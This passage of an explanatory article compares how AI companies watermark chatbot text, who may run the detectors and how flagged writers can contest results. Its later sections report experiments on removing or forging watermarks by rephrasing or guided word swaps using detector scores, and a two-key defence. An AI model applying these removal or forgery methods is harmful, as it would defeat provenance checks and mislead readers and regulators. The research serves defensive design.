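Another concern was false positives at scale. If a detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 10,000, a platform that checks 50 million unmarked texts a day will wrongly flag 5,000 of them. OpenAI was therefore studying signed metadata, which it said produces no false positives. However, people leave the metadata behind when they copy text out of a file.

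The post didn't mention that a watermark might drive customers away. Van der Watt's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* summarises two surveys that the Wall Street Journal reported. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In an internal survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a text detector would deter them from using ChatGPT. Van der Watt concludes that users want AI text to be easy to spot unless they generated it themselves.

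Assuming that the reluctant users had something to hide is a little unfair to assisted writers, who may want readers to recognise generated text without having their own work mistaken for it. The reported figures don't show how many did. They also don't show whether OpenAI cared more about non-native writers or about its revenue, since both were reasons to wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* counted non-native speakers among the users OpenAI wanted to attract. Aaronson thinks the fear of losing customers mattered most.

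### Google marks Gemini but restricts the detector

Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024 and has continued with newer models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. A writer who had Gemini polish her paper in 2025 may have submitted watermarked text, but hardly anyone could have detected the watermark. This reduced both its benefits and its risks.

Mowshowitz describes Google's detector as public, but Aaronson says Google "heavily restricted" access to it. The confusion may come from the software Google released for free, which lets anyone watermark text from their own model and test for that watermark. This software can't detect the watermark in Gemini's text without Gemini's key. Nemecek and colleagues used it for their experiments because no public tool could test the deployed systems, which supports Aaronson's account.

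### Anthropic marks everything

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 was about future models, but the company has since added watermarks to older ones. It now lists 19 Claude models that support watermarks. Text from those models also carries the watermark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

The watermark has no off switch, but on six of the older models it may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the settings that limit which words the program can draw. This doesn't help someone using the ordinary Claude app with its default settings.

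Raschka asked why Anthropic couldn't mark text only for users in the EU, since it adds the watermark while the model is running, without retraining it. A reader replied that text produced elsewhere might still be used in the EU. Anthropic said it didn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. A user's location is an imperfect guide to where the text will be used, because an American company can use Claude to write a report for customers in Paris.

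### Why exempt editing still gets a mark

Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, so every app that uses a supported model gets it. The program that picks each word doesn't need information about whether the customer asked for a grammar check or an essay, or whether EU law requires a mark.

Suppose a small company sells a grammar app that sends users' sentences to Claude. Everything the app does might count as standard editing, which EU law exempts. But Anthropic controls the program that embeds the watermark, so the app's maker can't use the exemption to give users unmarked text. Anthropic tells developers to work out for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products.

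If the same company used OpenAI's API instead, its output would carry no watermark unless the company turned watermarking on. Two apps could therefore make the same corrections to a paragraph, but only one would leave a watermark. The important questions about an editing tool such as Grammarly are which model does the rewriting and whether the tool's maker can control the watermark, and a writer can't answer either from the tool's name.

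Anthropic could try to recognise exempt requests, but mistakes would have serious consequences. Suppose 300,000 of a million requests are for exempt editing and a classifier sorts 95% of each kind correctly. It would watermark 15,000 edits that didn't need it and fail to watermark 35,000 texts that legally required it. Marking everything would avoid those 35,000 possible violations, but everyone whose use is exempt would get a watermark they didn't need.

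### OpenAI marks by region

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start watermarking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for EU users on all plans over the following weeks. It did not say which outputs were eligible, according to Rijo. API customers anywhere could switch the watermark on for selected models. OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that starting in one region would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

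The objections OpenAI raised in 2024 still apply. Rewording and translation weaken the watermark, and non-native writers can face stigma if someone finds a mark. But the law has changed, and OpenAI has turned marking on by default only where the law requires it.

This approach spares a researcher in Chicago but not one in Warsaw. It also shows that a company can mark text by region, at least at first, though it doesn't show that the method will cover all the text people use in the EU. Anthropic's approach marks both researchers' text.

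These differences could affect which tools employees use. The analysts Robert Stoneman and Bart Willemsen, quoted in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, expect some employees to avoid controls by using tools their employer hasn't approved. For example, an employee worried about Claude's watermark might paste a confidential draft into an unapproved chatbot instead. Another expert quoted in the article doubts that watermarks will change most people's everyday use of AI at this early stage.

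### Microsoft, Meta and Mistral

Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, and some of the text its customers receive from them already carries a watermark. Claude's text is watermarked in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. OpenAI said in October that it was also working with cloud partners on marking text from its models.

Meta has developed a watermark, TextSeal, and published the code. Its researchers list TextSeal among the watermarks used in production systems. With a newer version, Sander and colleagues detected 8 to 22 percentage points more of the marked 100-token answers than with the original, and repeated answers stayed just as varied. That makes short texts easier to check, but it could also expose more people who have a model rewrite a paragraph.

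Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice as providers, but the Code doesn't commit them to the same watermark. As of September, Nemecek and colleagues found no shared detection interface, so anyone wanting to know which company's model helped with a text would have to ask each company separately.

### Who can test a text, and who can contest the result

Access to the detectors is narrower than access to the chatbots.

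| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who may test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text, since 2024 | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions; some businesses |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text if the customer chooses | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

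Anthropic's list also includes EU civil-society groups. Businesses can get access if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Including law enforcement could help investigators trace a fraud, but also a leaked memo.

Suppose a university tells a student who has never used Claude that her essay carries Claude's watermark. She can't run the detector to check whether it made a mistake, because the list covers organisations rather than individual students. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrates its deployed detector, so she can't find out how often it makes mistakes either. Anthropic sets the threshold, decides who may run the test and would judge any dispute about the result.

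If a student used Claude to correct her English, the detector may be right, and she has to challenge the university's conclusion rather than the detector's result. She can cite Anthropic's support page, which calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and explains that Claude may have proofread or translated a person's work. But the page can't prove that Claude only corrected her essay, so she still needs drafts or other records.

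Holland & Hart gives lawyers similar advice about keeping records. The firm thinks marks may be useful for auditing how lawyers work, but not for deciding who wrote a document. For example, a judge could check whether a lawyer had followed the court's rules on disclosing AI use, even if Claude had only polished the lawyer's work. In that case, an accurate account of what Claude did might matter more than proving who wrote the first draft.

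OpenAI's detector gives only a yes-or-no result, which makes both kinds of dispute harder to settle. It doesn't show whether a text barely passed the threshold or exceeded it by a wide margin. A student who says the model made only small changes therefore can't cite a weak score as evidence, although a weak score wouldn't prove her claim.

### The argument for opening the detectors

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, objects that a company with sole control of its detector becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". A public detector would at least let an accused student repeat the university's test. She could also check her essay before handing it in and tell her teacher about any AI help that had left a watermark.

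In August, Aaronson understood Anthropic to be promising a detector that anyone could use. The detector is still in private preview, and Anthropic says it plans to expand access over time. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the mark. On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the EU law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

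OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", while its tools for checking images and audio are public. The difference is reasonable if people are likely to treat a text result as proof. But restricting the detector doesn't prevent that, because a university can misread a result as easily as a member of the public can, and its mistake may have worse consequences.

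Companies also worry that a public detector would help people remove a watermark or fake one. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much it would help. For the removal tests, they used a small open-weight model's answers to 1,000 questions, averaging about 360 tokens each. For the forgery tests, they tried to make 1,000 human answers look watermarked.

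The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Aaronson's rule with a single key. The detector had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The last column is for an attacker who can see the score for every token.

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Token-by-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by rephrasing | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Remove it by changing up to 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
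| Forge a mark by rephrasing | 0% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Forge it by changing up to 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |

A yes-or-no detector helps someone remove a watermark mainly by letting him test paraphrases until one passes. But rephrasing works 70% of the time even without a detector, so keeping the detector secret gives limited protection.

Detailed scores are much more dangerous, because they show an attacker which words to replace. With them, he could make more than half of the human answers look machine-written by changing at most a tenth of the words. Giving him only an overall score wouldn't solve the problem, because he could remove a word and estimate its contribution from the change in the score.

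For public use, a yes-or-no answer is safer than a score, although a score would be more useful to an accused writer. Someone could still try different texts until one triggered a false positive, but at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 that would take about 1,000 attempts on average. A company could make this harder by limiting how many texts each person may check.

### Publishing half of the key

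Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that uses two keys. The model picks one at random for each token. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. Text that nobody has tampered with should match both keys about equally well.

Suppose a forger wants to make a person's 220-token article look machine-written. Under Aaronson's rule, ordinary text scores about 1 per token, so the article starts with a total of about 220 for each key. The forger uses the public detector to choose replacement words that raise the public total to 320, but can't see the private total, which stays at about 220.

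The average of the two totals is now 270, high enough for the company's full test to report a watermark. But the public total is 100 higher than the private one. In unmarked text of this length, a gap of more than about 65 in that direction would occur only around once in 1,000 texts. The company can therefore tell that someone has probably tampered with the article.

In experiments, the strongest forgery made the watermark test flag almost all the human texts as watermarked, but the tampering test caught most of these forgeries. Trying to remove the mark instead makes the public total unusually low. The public detector helped attackers remove the mark only when they could change few words, because ordinary rephrasing already worked well.

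Only half of the tokens carry the public key's signal, so the public test needs about twice as much text as the company's own to reach the same confidence. Checking for tampering also raises the overall risk of an error on unmarked text from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

Two keys would help the owner of the forged article only if the company agreed to run its private test. *DHMark* (2026) describes another approach, PVMark, which uses a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof. With it, the company could prove that it had run its detector correctly without revealing the key. That would answer part of Gurley's complaint, but it wouldn't show whether the threshold was fair.

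Neither method protects an assisted writer from an accurate result. If Claude rewrote her paper, the text would match both keys, and the company could prove the match. A public detector would also let any client, employer or stranger run the test. Milis and colleagues measure what attackers would gain from open detection, but they don't measure how often people would misjudge assisted writers. Opening the detector would help her only if it came with clear limits on what a positive result can prove.

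### What outsiders would need to check

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure is that outsiders can't verify what companies say about their watermarks. They set out five requirements:

1. Companies should release matched outputs from the deployed model, with and without the watermark. They should also provide a detector that gives scores, and explain which scores count as a match.
2. They should disclose the watermark's settings, including its strength and whether it switches off when the model has little choice of words.
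3. Accredited auditors should inspect how companies manage their keys. Companies should also publish their detectors' error rates and their rules for access, and people should have a way to dispute a result that doesn't depend on the company alone.
4. Everyone should use the same testing protocol and report results separately by language and type of content.
5. Companies should offer a common way to submit a text and get a scored answer from each provider's detector. They should also agree on how to handle cases where a file's signed metadata and its text watermark disagree.

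Meeting the first requirement would do the most to answer the questions about assisted writing. With access to the detector, researchers could take people's drafts, have Claude edit them, and measure how often the detector flags the results. Nemecek and colleagues think this would take little work, because a company can produce matched outputs by changing one setting and its detector already computes a score. They regard the lack of this evidence as the companies' choice.

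The call for scores can be reconciled with Milis and colleagues' results if only vetted researchers and auditors receive the scores. Nemecek and colleagues allow for such an arrangement. The public could get a yes-or-no answer, while an independent examiner could see the score when a student contests a result.

If companies disclosed their watermark settings, writers could also better understand how much of a watermark an editing tool adds to their text. If the watermark switches off whenever the next word is nearly certain, sentences the model copies unchanged should add no signal, even in a long thesis. Regulators have a reason to ask about this setting too, because it could leave most code and many short factual answers unmarked.

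OpenAI has said it will release its watermarking technology as open source and add details to its technical report. This would let outsiders test the method on other models, as they already can with Google's and Meta's methods. They would still need OpenAI's settings to know how the watermark works in ChatGPT.

No company can meet the last three requirements alone, because an auditor has to be independent and a common protocol or interface needs agreement among competitors. Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the European Commission set binding common rules if it finds the voluntary Code inadequate. Those rules could include an independent appeal for writers whose text a detector has flagged, which the Code doesn't provide.
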